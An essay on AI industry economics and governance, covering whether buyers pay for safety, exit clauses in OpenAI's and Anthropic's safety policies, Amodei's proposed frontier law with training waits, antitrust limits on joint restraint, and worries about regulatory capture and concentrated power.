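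PitchBook sells data to investors, and Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, had published the same 54 per cent figure in December 2025. The argument about loyalty is also weaker for companies such as DoorDash, which can move many of their uses to another model almost at once.

Even if PitchBook is right, customers who pay for integration and support aren't necessarily paying for safety. A business benefits directly from a model that doesn't delete its files, invent a refund policy or expose its data. It gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a virus, because that benefit is spread across everyone, including competitors' customers. We should expect buyers to pay for reliability and data security, but not much for protection against catastrophe.

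There is little independent evidence on what caution has cost frontier developers. A good survey would ask companies to choose between models that differ in price, accuracy, refusal rate and safety record, then estimate from their choices how much more they would pay for each improvement. Asking buyers whether they care about safety is less useful, because nearly everyone will say yes.

### Promises with an exit

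Both companies have made it easier to relax their own rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

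In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat, which looks like the kind of release the clause describes. But the following month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections than its predecessor. A company with an exit clause won't necessarily use it, although the temptation will probably grow if open models keep catching up.

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced its promise to pause with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense for the company to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

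OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a competitor acts recklessly, and OpenAI has to say publicly that it is using the clause. Anthropic dropped its general commitment in advance, and the narrower one that replaced it lapses if a competitor gets close. Outsiders will find OpenAI's clause easier to check.

Tech Trenches suggests that the promise became too expensive to keep. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it first adopted the policy, less than a three-hundredth of its value after the share sale. If that explanation is right, we should expect companies to revise their expensive promises as they grow and keep only those that cost little.

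### Asking for common rules

A rule that binds every developer would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind its competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves very fast while political institutions barely move.

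In November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, although Axios described a post on Anthropic's blog in June as calling for a global one.

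The wait would affect a developer's technical lead more than its revenue, because it applies to using a model in research and the developer could presumably sell the model in the meantime. If every frontier developer observed the wait, none would fall behind the others. If only American companies did, an independent foreign developer could gain two or three months with each generation. In the earlier calculation, a delay of that size used up a six-month lead within three generations.

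The companies could in theory agree to wait without a law, but Felstead explains that competitors who jointly hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids rivals from restricting output together. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter them. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to spell out which kinds of cooperation on safety the law permits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the laboratories with government measures. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to admit evaluators even if no other company does.

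### Regulatory capture and concentrated power

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where established firms shape the rules in their own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had a record share sale in the same month and a large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one.

The most burdensome parts of the plan, the wait and the government's power to stop training, would fall on the companies closest to the frontier, including Anthropic. A firm that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to start with those measures. The effect on competition depends on where the law sets its threshold. A company that customises an existing model would probably never reach it. If the plan does protect incumbents, it will protect them from startups that train their own models, such as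 Thinking Machines, which would face the full set of rules as soon as they caught up, without the staff and money that the leaders already have.

The plan would also concentrate power in the government. An official who can block training can use that power for other ends, and the administration has already cut Anthropic off from federal work. A law that preserved Anthropic's lead would also preserve the influence of its seven founders, because a single share gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, according to the company's filing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues that competition helps to prevent concentration of power, although it also proposes shared safety standards.

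### Would the rules bind companies that recombine?

Amodei's proposal would not affect most companies that recombine existing components. The dentists' software firm trains nothing near the frontier, and Cursor's Composer 2 took perhaps a third as much computing as GPT-5, so the law would cover it only if the threshold were low. OpenAI's cybersecurity proposals go further and would have governments require companies that run models for others, companies that build products on them, and even users to secure the systems they control. The dentists' firm would have to protect patients' records and its appointment software, but this would not slow it down much or stop it from using a strong open model.

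Only a rule on the makers of open-weight models would do that, and the leading makers are Chinese. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster. American law could forbid companies to use those competitors' models, as the House committees propose for federal systems, but making Moonshot or Z.ai wait 60 days would take an agreement with Beijing.
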